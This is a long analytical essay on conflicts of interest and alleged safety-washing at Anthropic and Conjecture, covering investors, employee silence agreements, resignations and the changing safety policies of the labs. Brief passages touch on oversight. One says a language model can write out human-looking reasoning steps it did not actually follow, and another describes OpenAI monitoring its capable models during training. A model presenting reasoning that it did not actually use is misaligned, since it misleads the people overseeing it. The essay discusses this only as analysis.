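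80,000 Hours, which has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, also sends people to the labs. Remmelt Ellen complained privately to its staff that its job board described jobs such as IT support at OpenAI and prompt engineering at Anthropic as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, without warning applicants about either company's record. Nine months later he reported that the staff had removed one of the jobs he had flagged and changed little else. Another forum user replied to one of his later posts that the Anthropic listings seemed to have at least a vague connection to safety. An adviser who has encouraged people to join a lab has a reason to keep thinking well of it, because thinking badly of it would mean the advice was a mistake.

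Far more money may be coming. At the share offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion, roughly nine times what Coefficient Giving has directed in twelve years. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of them newly rich, and it matches their gifts of stock with its own shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had already recorded a large charitable expense in the accounts it showed investors before the offering.

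This can affect what a nonprofit says even if nobody threatens it. A director who hopes for a grant next year and doesn't know which donor will decide may leave the harshest paragraph out of a report. But many Anthropic employees fear AI as much as the company's critics do, and some may want to fund those critics.

### What the investors say

Tallinn replied to his critics in the comments on Ellen's history of Anthropic. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He wrote that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists without him, perhaps on better terms. He can also give away more when he is richer, and he thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly. AI shares should do well in that case, so the investment works as a kind of insurance.

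He conceded that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and that the risk of seeming to approve of the company had made him hesitate. He had discussed that risk with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute Soares now runs. But when he imagined a world in which he had refused to invest, it did not seem obviously better.

The computer scientist Wei Dai also had a chance to invest but declined. He did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias his thinking and public statements towards Anthropic. Tallinn considered Dai's example a fair criticism of himself. He cited *functional decision theory*, which says people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way, so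 an investor can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have invested. Dai replied that he did not endorse this use of the theory because he doubted people's decisions are linked closely enough for it to apply.

Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. That answers the charge that he sped up AI, but Dai's worry about bias applies even if the investment made no difference. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which is the best evidence that Tallinn's stake has not silenced the people around him.

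Moskovitz has also embarrassed Anthropic by saying publicly that he had understood it would not advance the frontier. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes the temptation of personal gain, but if the nonprofit makes grants, it will still have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

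### What the employees say

Carlsmith published his doubts about Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* before he started work there. He wrote that the company might help cause human extinction, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He did not think any private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he thought that helping to decide what character Claude should have could do a lot of good. On this view, someone can do useful work at a lab without believing that the lab's existence is good for the world.

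Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself. They had a chance to ask for changes, but few press officers would have chosen to publish what he wrote about extinction. The post doesn't show how free he will feel to speak after several years as an employee.

Another employee, who joined Anthropic in 2021, responded to Ellen that many of his factual claims were wrong and that his essay was one-sided. This employee had written down grounds for resigning in advance, including a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about that policy, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee had also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

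This is a sensible precaution against bias, because it is easier to set a standard honestly before money depends on it. But it works only if the standard is specific. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, another commenter asked why that did not count as a violation. The commenter acknowledged that Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but if a company can rewrite any rule that becomes too burdensome, it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

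The employee also claimed to know a lot that wasn't public, and still disagreed strongly with Ellen. Outsiders can't check what the employee knew, but they shouldn't dismiss the claim either. Someone who has seen the evidence and reached a favourable conclusion may be biased or just better informed.

### Whether deception would have produced whistleblowers

In the dispute over whether safety-washing requires intent, one participant argued that a deliberate deception at Anthropic would have led some true believers to resign and say so. This argument is more convincing if many people would have known. Suppose that each person who knew had a 3% chance of exposing the deception. The chance that at least one would speak up is 95% if 100 people knew, but 26% if ten did. The 3% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, whereas colleagues with the same friends and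 the same kind of contract may all keep quiet. Still, it suggests that a company could hide a private conversation among executives much more easily than a fake research programme.

Some believers have resigned and spoken out. Jacob Coxon, who worked on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts had 169 million views within days.

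Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, since employees receive their first shares after six, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company as well.

Coxon did not allege deception. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought that what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify continuing. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the safety work was real but not enough to withstand the pressure on it.

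His resignation gives the whistleblower argument some support, because he could have exposed any fake safety research to a vast audience but described something else. The support is limited, since he had spent only four months at the company and did not work on safety.

Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment work at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. So Anthropic's staff can say in public that the technology may kill everyone and that their employer doesn't know how to prevent it, which few companies would tolerate.

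It may be harder to say that Anthropic itself is making things worse. Hubinger criticised the state of the science but defended his employer's intentions. Amodei told Anderson Cooper in an interview that month that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Soares, posting as So8res, notes that Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Coxon was right about what he had said, since he had accused both companies by name. Amodei readily agreed with a warning about AI in general but played down the part about his own company.

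Other researchers left more quietly. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind moved to independent safety research that September after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. Ivan Vendrov, who was at Anthropic about three years earlier, is sympathetic to the company but also critical. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he describes a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there and that he now sees throughout the San Francisco Bay Area. If he is right, people stay silent partly because they are too frightened and too well paid to think clearly, and this would be true even without confidentiality agreements.

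### What departing staff may say

For several years, little could be inferred from former employees' silence, because some of them had signed contracts that required it. Nanda, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, signed one of the secret severance agreements that Mikhail Samin later criticised and received a cash payment in return. The company had not threatened to take back anything he had already earned, but in hindsight he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. After Oliver Habryka exposed the practice in July 2024, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him from the agreement, and it did.

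Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who later defended the METR redactions, said at the time that Anthropic had put such terms into its severance agreements by default and had begun removing them on 1 June, after deciding that they conflicted with its mission. He said the company had never tied them to shares that employees already owned. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

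McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka replied that the agreements he knew of had clearly forbidden it, and called McCandlish's statement an apparent lie. A former employee confirmed that their own agreement had been explicit, but thought McCandlish might not have known this. Anthropic then said it was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements.

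Someone who had run a start-up defended Anthropic by pointing out that these clauses are standard. Two templates this person had received, one from a leading law firm, contained both. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and they want to avoid a public quarrel in which they can't give their side without legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably copied the terms without much thought. That is a poor excuse for a company that tells the public to rely on its employees' consciences, and the secrecy made matters worse because readers could not tell which former employees were free to speak.

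The promise not to enforce the terms over safety was also unclear about what counted as safety. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, or what its leaders had told investors, would have had to guess whether the company considered that a safety concern.

OpenAI's terms were harsher because people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a survey of former staff from May 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported their release by then. Several of the possible signers held jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI, such as Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. A participant in the discussion was confident that OpenAI had since released nearly everyone, except where both sides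 had promised not to disparage each other. The participant also thought Anthropic's leaders probably had agreements of that kind. If so, they may be unable to say everything they know about OpenAI, their closest rival.

Employees can also complain internally, but in 2024 those complaints went to Anthropic's founders. Anonymous reports that the company had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy went to McCandlish by default. Employees who did not trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for such reports. After an outsider pointed out that this would be awkward for anyone complaining about her brother, an employee offered to suggest adding another director.

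### Fear and honest disagreement

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks claimed that some groups, which he did not name, had privately backed the MisAnthropic Statement but were afraid to sign it. Naming them would have exposed them to whatever they feared, but without names nobody can check the claim or ask the groups for their reasons. Hendrycks had organised support for the statement, so he had an interest in making that support look wider than the list of signatories. He has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a token salary. The claim may still be true, and he was well placed to hear of such cases.

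A little hearsay supports the same side. In a comment on Ellen's history, one newcomer to the field wrote that a few people had complained to them about Open Philanthropy. These people felt it had made public campaigning for AI safety policies harder because it was concerned about the effect on Anthropic. The newcomer didn't name the people who complained either.

But plenty of people with ties to the labs' investors have criticised Anthropic openly. Hendrycks's own centre received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Soares, whose institute has taken money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, as did Tegmark and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Habryka, whose organisation has received grants through Tallinn's fund, once wrote that he could barely distinguish the moral character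 of Anthropic's leaders from that of the people who ran Bankman-Fried's exchange. These examples show that the money doesn't silence everyone, but it may still silence people with smaller reputations and fewer alternatives.

A group might also have refused to sign because it disagreed. The text calls Anthropic "reckless" and does not mention anything the company has done well. Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, thinks it is possible to "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He says Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems of AI safety are hard but solvable with its methods, while people who think they are much harder than that find things "rather grim for everyone". Two researchers with no financial interest in the company could therefore reach opposite verdicts. An organisation such as METR has a further reason not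 to sign such texts, because it needs access to Anthropic and its readers need to believe it has not made up its mind.

To show that fear is keeping people quiet, critics would need examples of people whose private opinions are harsher than their public ones, and a reason to think money or friendship explains the difference. Nanda's agreement proves that Anthropic once paid for silence, but not that he had anything damning to say. Carlsmith's post and Hubinger's reply to Coxon are evidence against the critics' claim, since both men stated alarming opinions publicly despite their jobs. Only Hendrycks's claim directly describes a gap between private and public views. He could make it much stronger without exposing anyone by letting a journalist trusted by both sides speak to the groups in confidence and report how many there were and what they feared.

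Another test will come in spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can first sell or give away most of their shares. If money has been keeping them quiet, more of them should criticise the company once they have sold. A few resignations would be weak evidence, because people who suddenly become rich often leave their jobs anyway. It would be stronger evidence if those who left described things they had known for years but had not felt able to say.

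## The case against Conjecture

Conjecture faced many of the same accusations as Anthropic, although in 2023 it had only about 22 employees and no frontier model. The most detailed criticism, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, appeared that June under the name Omega, a pseudonym for two people who feared retaliation. It called Conjecture's research weak, questioned its chief executive's honesty and advised people not to work there. Conjecture called it "a hit piece, whether intentional or not", and Omega published that reply alongside the critique.

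### From EleutherAI to a company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture with a team of four in late 2021, though Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* dates the founding to March 2022. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a loose group of volunteers that built language models and gave them away. They wanted a company partly because EleutherAI's lack of organisation had frustrated them.

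In 2022 Conjecture raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, including former GitHub head Nat Friedman, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried. Conjecture's founders argued that a for-profit company could grow quickly and still leave them free to expand their alignment research. They kept most of the votes, and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. Conjecture had no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

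In July 2022 Conjecture published a policy on *infohazards*, meaning information that could do harm if it spread. The company kept its projects separate, so employees might not know what their colleagues were working on, or even that a project existed. Leahy, who coordinated the policy, could see everything. Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules, but said none had publicly done so.

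Omega compared the policy to how hedge funds keep secrets, and thought it stricter than necessary. Omega also worried that only Leahy could tell whether the company was adding to the danger, and that he or a majority of the owners could scrap the policy at any time. A commenter replied that merely having such a policy put Conjecture "leagues above" OpenAI and Anthropic. The policy addressed the complaint that safety research ends up advancing capabilities, but it also weakened a check on management, because employees cannot object to projects they don't know about.

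### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture first worked mainly on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. In late 2022 it turned to a new plan. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. A system is boundable if its developers can say in advance what it won't be able to do. Conjecture wanted such systems to reason in steps like a person's, so that people could follow how the systems reached an answer. It thought building them would be far simpler than aligning a superintelligence, and a useful step towards it.

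Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* contrasts the plan with a risky "default" path, on which a company trains one extremely powerful model, makes it as general as possible and gives it free use of tools. Conjecture proposed a different sequence:

1. Train language models for specific, predictable tasks.
2. Build larger systems from these components, and use language models sparingly.
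3. Automate real work with procedures that have proved reliable.
4. Use those procedures to take on harder and more complex work.

A system for paying invoices, for instance, might use a small model to read the amount, ordinary code to compare it with the order and a person to approve the payment. If no component can reach the bank account, the developers know the system cannot pay a fraudster by itself. But they would have to trust the judgement of a general-purpose agent that had the company's passwords.

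This approach struggles with long chains of steps because errors add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step procedure succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step one only about 37%. People can catch some of the mistakes, but then the system saves less work. Dividing up the work can limit what a badly behaved component can do, but the language models inside the components remain hard to understand, since a model can write out human-looking steps without having reached its answer that way. One of Omega's readers, who had criticised Conjecture's approach elsewhere, argued that language models probably do not think like people.

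Omega called the plan extremely ambitious and complained that Conjecture was withholding the details needed to judge it. Several people had asked for a concrete research path but got no answer. Omega suggested that if the details were dangerous, Conjecture could show them to a few trusted researchers. This was reasonable, because a company that asks for money and staff for a secret plan should let someone outside check it.

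### Whether the research was any good

Omega thought that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper. Omega examined three publications that the company's leaders had valued in 2022: the infohazard policy and two research posts. *Simulators* describes a large language model as something that can imitate many different characters or processes, depending on the prompt. The other post introduced the *polytope lens*, a way of studying a neural network by dividing its internal activity into regions where the network behaves simply. Omega thought both posts had too little evidence and were too confident. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly.

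A commenter, Marius, objected that Conjecture was doing *hits-based* research, in which a lab tries many risky ideas, hoping that one succeeds spectacularly. Conjecture had labelled much of its work as preliminary, so he thought it unfair to hold that work to conference standards. He argued that people should judge such a lab by how it works, and he liked that Conjecture had responded to early disappointments by trying new ideas faster. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that funders cannot support everyone who claims to be pursuing a rare success, so a lab's defenders should give specific reasons to expect one. Omega asked how long a team of twenty with $10 million should have before anyone expected results.

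Early failures are weak evidence against a team. If a good team has a 5% chance of a breakthrough on each project, it will have none after ten projects about 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought a team was equally likely to be good or hopeless should, after ten projects without one, lower their estimate that it is good from 50% to about 37%.

One of the preliminary projects became influential. It used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This makes each feature more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise. Marius said in 2023 that several independent researchers had changed direction because of this and similar work, some of which had taken about three people two weeks. A former Conjecture researcher writes in *Intellectual Progress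 in 2025* (2026) that he "helped start the SAE boom" while working there. He is describing his own achievement, and a popular method doesn't necessarily make AI safer. But Omega mentioned the sparse autoencoder post only in passing, so Marius was right that a lab's early output can be easy to misjudge.

Conjecture's leaders also seem to have undervalued the sparse autoencoder work, and a lab that bets on rare successes needs to recognise them. According to another commenter, Leahy told the interpretability team to work on cognitive emulation instead, and most of them left. They included Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the sparse autoencoder post.

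### Leahy's record and what he told outsiders

Omega thought Conjecture's leaders had too little research experience to guide others. Leahy had a computer science degree and two years of professional work in machine learning. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he claimed to have replicated GPT-2. His model had a perplexity (lower is better) of 43.79 on a standard test. OpenAI's full model scored 18.34, and even its smallest version scored 29.41. Leahy later admitted that he had let test data mix with his training data and had evaluated a half-trained model.

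One commenter dismissed this as a bug in a college project. Omega itself accepted that building even a partial copy was impressive for an undergraduate, and Leahy corrected the claim publicly. The episode is weak evidence of how he ran a company several years later. The point about inexperienced leaders is stronger, although Conjecture did hire some experienced people. One of them, who wrote *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, had finished a doctorate and worked as a researcher at Oxford before he joined.

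Omega also criticised Leahy for changing his mind about openness. In 2021 Leahy argued that releasing large language models would help alignment, and a year later he published one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. A reader replied that criticising people for changing their minds discourages them from doing so publicly. Omega answered that Leahy had moved from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or explanation. The reader was right that changing his mind doesn't make Leahy untrustworthy, but it does mean that outsiders could not count on Conjecture to keep its policy if he changed his mind again.

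The most serious accusation was that Leahy gave different people different accounts of the company. A safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in products, although its main focus was safety. Omega also reported that the company had exaggerated its standing in the field to government officials and was losing their goodwill. The sources for these claims were confidential. Conjecture said it could not answer such vague reports and accused Omega of relying mostly on private discussions with funders in August 2022. Omega replied that more than 90% of the critique came from public information and the authors' own views. Conjecture offered to publish the 2022 discussions if the other participants agreed.

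Marius asked current and former staff, who said Leahy was very direct about wanting to prevent catastrophe. As far as Marius knew, every investor understood this. Omega then clarified that Leahy had not hidden his interest in safety, but had given investors the impression that products came first. A commenter unconnected with Omega had independently reached the same view, though perhaps from the same rumours.

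If the accusation is true, Conjecture misled its investors by understating its commitment to safety, which is the reverse of safety-washing. It would have been safety-washing if Conjecture had told investors the truth and exaggerated that commitment to recruits or charitable funders. Nobody published the pitches, so outsiders cannot tell whom, if anyone, the company misled.

### The pull of investors and products

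Conjecture released its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, in early 2023. Omega estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, and thought Verbalize was no more powerful than free alternatives such as OpenAI's Whisper. One reader pointed out that Verbalize could apparently tell speakers apart, which Whisper could not do by itself.

Omega feared that this business would draw Conjecture into the race. If a product succeeded, a competitor could copy it and run it on a better model. Conjecture would then have to train cutting-edge models itself or pay a frontier company for access to one. Omega thought Conjecture would probably struggle to develop products and then try to build bigger models. They recommended "springing governance", under which control would pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain value or powerful AI seemed imminent.

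Marius asked how Omega knew that the investors did not share the founders' concerns. Omega replied that investors normally want profit, and that Friedman had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source models. The investors' private views may not have mattered much, though, because Conjecture needed revenue or more investment to pay its staff even if every existing investor was worried about AI.

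Omega's evidence that Leahy had already sped up AI came from his time at EleutherAI. In 2021 the group released GPT-J, then the largest open model of its kind, according to Wikipedia. Emad Mostaque recruited much of the first team for his company Stability AI from EleutherAI's online community, and the company later raised $100 million and released the image generator Stable Diffusion. Dan Hendrycks, who later organised the MisAnthropic Statement, had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Safety researchers also used EleutherAI's models, but Omega concluded that the group had mostly failed in its safety aims.

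Conjecture replied that Omega was blaming the wrong people, arguing that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence "because they want to", not because investors demanded it. Omega agreed that Conjecture had contributed far less to the race than OpenAI or Anthropic, but did not think this excused it. The EleutherAI history shows that Leahy helped spread capabilities before he founded Conjecture, but it is weak evidence about the company, which kept most of its work secret and released products that Omega itself considered unremarkable.

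### The advice not to work there

The first version of the critique advised against working at Conjecture. Marius thought the advice needed much stronger evidence, since someone who believed in cognitive emulation might reasonably join. Rohin replied that people should not demand more evidence for a warning than for a recommendation. He argued that a company always has a reason to recommend itself, while critics usually gain nothing by warning people away. He added that the company will correct mistakes in a warning, but nobody has much reason to correct mistakes in praise.

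Marius accepted Rohin's argument, though he would still have worded the warning differently. On 16 June, Omega softened the warning to say that most other AI safety organisations would generally be better places to work. The new version made an exception for people who were excited by cognitive emulation, needed little mentoring and could resist pressure to work on capabilities.

Employees disagreed with the warning too. One wrote that he had grown a lot at Conjecture, and that all six colleagues he asked felt the same. But another commenter had heard at least half a dozen accounts from people who had worked there or considered it, none of them positive. This commenter added that Conjecture had cancelled an interpretability workshop after some participants had already flown to Britain. Neither sample is reliable, because unhappy employees tend to leave and people with complaints are more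 likely to share them.

Conjecture pointed out that Omega recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, although none of those companies' leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. It also accused the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, of helping to safety-wash GPT-4 by testing it. Omega called this view reasonable but did not endorse it. Conjecture had a point. If it was risky to work at a small company that might one day join the AI race, it was also risky to strengthen the companies already leading it. Omega could answer that those companies' safety teams had produced better research than Conjecture had.

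### The comparison with Redwood Research

Omega had already criticised Redwood Research, a nonprofit with funding similar to Conjecture's that also hired many people without research experience in machine learning. Omega thought that Redwood, like Conjecture, had achieved too little for its money and should engage more with other machine learning researchers. Marius made the same objection about hits-based research in both cases. These criticisms clearly do not depend on a lab being commercial. Omega still rated Redwood's research well above Conjecture's, and money cannot easily explain the difference, since the two had similar funding and recruits.

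The worries about investors and products that advance capabilities depend on Conjecture being commercial. The accusation that Leahy told different people different things depends on this only partly, because a nonprofit can also tailor its story to each donor. Secrecy and a powerful chief executive can cause trouble in either kind of organisation. Becoming a nonprofit would have removed the pressure to sell products, but it would not have resolved most of Omega's other complaints.

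### What became of Conjecture

By December 2024, Conjecture was describing its plan as "cognitive software". Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, warned that on its current path AI would probably leave people to "drown in terrible AI slop" or worse. The version posted on LessWrong, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, argued that society had learned to manage the risks of aviation and could do the same with AI if developers built it more like well-made software. That month Conjecture also published tutorials on building a text-based game and a simple web app with its new product, Tactics. These tutorials may attract customers, but they hardly test whether the method can keep a dangerous system under control.

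According to Wikipedia, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was ending and that he was joining the campaign group ControlAI as its US director. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* reports that he said the company had ended after a pivot to products.

| What Omega said in 2023 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conjecture would probably make major changes of direction | It did, and moved further towards products |
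| It had no solid plan for combining profit and safety | It turned to products and then closed |
| It would probably scale up language models and join the race | It did not become a frontier developer |
| Its early research had little value | Its work on sparse autoencoders proved influential |
| Leahy's outreach might damage relations with policymakers | He spoke at the first AI Safety Summit and testified to Canada's House of Commons |

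Omega was therefore right that the business was fragile but wrong about how it would probably fail. The invitations show that policymakers were still willing to listen to Leahy, though he may have annoyed some of them. The closure doesn't prove that cognitive emulation was a bad idea. Conjecture had failed to raise most of the money it wanted from investors who cared about AI safety, and many start-ups with sound technology close for lack of money.

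### Opposing the race while running an AI company

In March 2023, shortly after Conjecture released Verbalize, Leahy signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Omega's preferred labs had not signed it. That November, he worked with ControlAI to persuade governments to pause AGI development.

The letter would not have stopped Conjecture from selling a transcription service, so signing it was consistent with running the company. But Omega argued that any successful product built on language models would attract investment to the whole field. Leahy also planned to build a series of products on Conjecture's own models. If one had succeeded, he would have helped finance an industry he wanted governments to restrain.

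Leahy did better than Dario Amodei at fulfilling the duty Nate Soares describes, which is to try to end the race. Conjecture told its critics in 2023 that the best way to stop the race was to ban the development of superintelligence, whereas Amodei still rejected a pause in November 2026. However, Leahy had much less to lose from a ban. Conjecture had no frontier model to give up, and limits on general-purpose systems might have helped it sell bounded ones. Leahy's move to ControlAI suggests he meant what he said, although Conjecture was closing anyway.

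Conjecture's history gives some support to Anthropic's claim that a safety lab needs frontier models to fund its research, since Conjecture had none and ran short of money. It also counts against the claim that a company must lead in AI to be heard by governments. Leahy was heard while running a company of a few dozen people at most, though neither the summit nor the Canadian parliament agreed to the pause he asked for.

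## What evidence would settle the disagreement

Omega's critique of Conjecture contained predictions, so three years later anyone could check which had come true. Anthropic's critics and defenders mostly explain events afterward, and both sides can usually find an explanation that fits. They would learn more from tests where they expect different results and state their predictions beforehand.

### Acceleration

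Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tracked how fast their models improve, but each used its own index. A better test would have one evaluator give the same tasks to several companies' models every few months, including unreleased models. If Anthropic drives the race, its models' progress should speed up first, and its rivals should then spend more and speed up too. If the progress would have come anyway, it should speed up at all the companies at about the same time. METR already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could run this test if they agreed.

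OpenAI may have sped up as well. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes "rapid progress in our internal research" but gives no figures. Even a simultaneous speed-up would not clear Anthropic, because the companies might be racing each other or have all bought the same new chips.

To tell whether a safety lab's launch speeds up its rivals, researchers would need the plans those rivals made beforehand as well as their release dates and spending afterwards. Suppose a rival plans to release a model on 1 June, Anthropic launches one on 1 April, and the rival then moves its release to 1 May. Anthropic's launch probably brought the release forward by a month, but someone who knows only the final date cannot tell. Companies keep such plans private, though the consumers suing over the proposed slowdown might obtain some if their case gets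 far enough. Researchers would need to study many launches, since a rival can change its plans for other reasons. They should also include launches by companies such as xAI, to see whether a safety lab puts less pressure on rivals than an ordinary competitor.

### Influence on rivals

If the race to the top works, rivals should adopt a safety practice soon after Anthropic does and before any law requires it. If companies adopt safety practices mainly because governments require them, they should do so around legal deadlines. Much of the data already exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies' policies contain which practices, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the policies with the relevant American and European rules. Someone would still have to find out when each company first adopted each practice.

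Meta's case shows why the legal dates matter. In April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic introduced its similar Risk Reports, Meta promised to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. California's SB 53 already required such summaries, so the law is a likelier explanation than imitation of Anthropic. Filters against biological misuse are a better test of Anthropic's influence because the laws do not prescribe them. Anthropic says some companies have built filters similar to its own, though fear of being blamed for an attack could also explain that.

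Competitors can also influence Anthropic. GovAI points out that Anthropic now promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. In August OpenAI described a system that monitors its most capable models during training and testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If Anthropic has nothing as good, its promise should lead it to build something similar.

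### Whether rivals loosened their policies after Anthropic did

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. This created a *natural experiment*, an abrupt change to one thing that researchers did not arrange, which lets them compare what happened before and after. If rivals follow Anthropic, they should have loosened their own policies afterwards.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the review panel found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, but this finding does not show which company did so first.

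The companies' own documents show that their safety policies have changed. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its policy: *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), *Version 2.0* (2025), *Version 3.0* (2025) and *Version 3.1* (2026). Meta replaced its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*. OpenAI announced its revised policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported what the company would now consider releasing.

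| Date | Company | Policy on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | If safeguards are not ready, it "would put on hold" development or deployment, or add other protocols |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | "Stop development" of a critical-risk model |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Its response "may involve" a hold |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | It might release a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one |
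| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | The response plan no longer mentions a hold, and rivals' weak safeguards can count in favour of a release |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | It drops the promise to pause unilaterally |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | The response plan still has no hold, but the policy adds earlier warning levels and stronger security |

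OpenAI loosened its policy ten months before Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind removed its hold five months before, so Anthropic's change cannot have caused either. This timing counts against the idea that Anthropic led the retreat. It is also some evidence against the race to the top, because both rivals weakened their pledges while Anthropic still had its own.

Meta's new policy is stricter than its old one in some respects, although it looks at first like an imitation of Anthropic's because it came six weeks later and replaced "stop" with "develop". The conditions for continuing work on a critical-risk model changed much less than that wording. The old policy barred further work until Meta had identified adequate safeguards. The new one allows it only once Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also added loss of control to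 the dangers the policy covers, and it broadened the definition of a critical model. A model used to count only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster, but now it can count if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to one.

Google DeepMind's April version was also stronger on balance, according to a GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company added protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals, including background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The reviewer complained that the policy still did not explain who could block a release. xAI had not updated its policy by 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. So no major rival clearly loosened its policy in the first three months after Anthropic did.

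That result does not prove that Anthropic has no influence. There is no good comparison group, because every frontier company learned of the change at the same time, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published frameworks to loosen. New laws also discouraged loosening. California's took effect in January, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to meet Californian and European requirements. Without those laws, rivals might have loosened their frameworks as Anthropic did. Six or seven weeks is also a short time to rewrite a long policy, so Meta and Google DeepMind may have settled most of theirs before February.

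A clear loosening would have been just as hard to interpret. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, whose frameworks allow them to weigh their models' risk against that of competitors' models. A rival that loosened its policy in March might simply have been continuing that trend.

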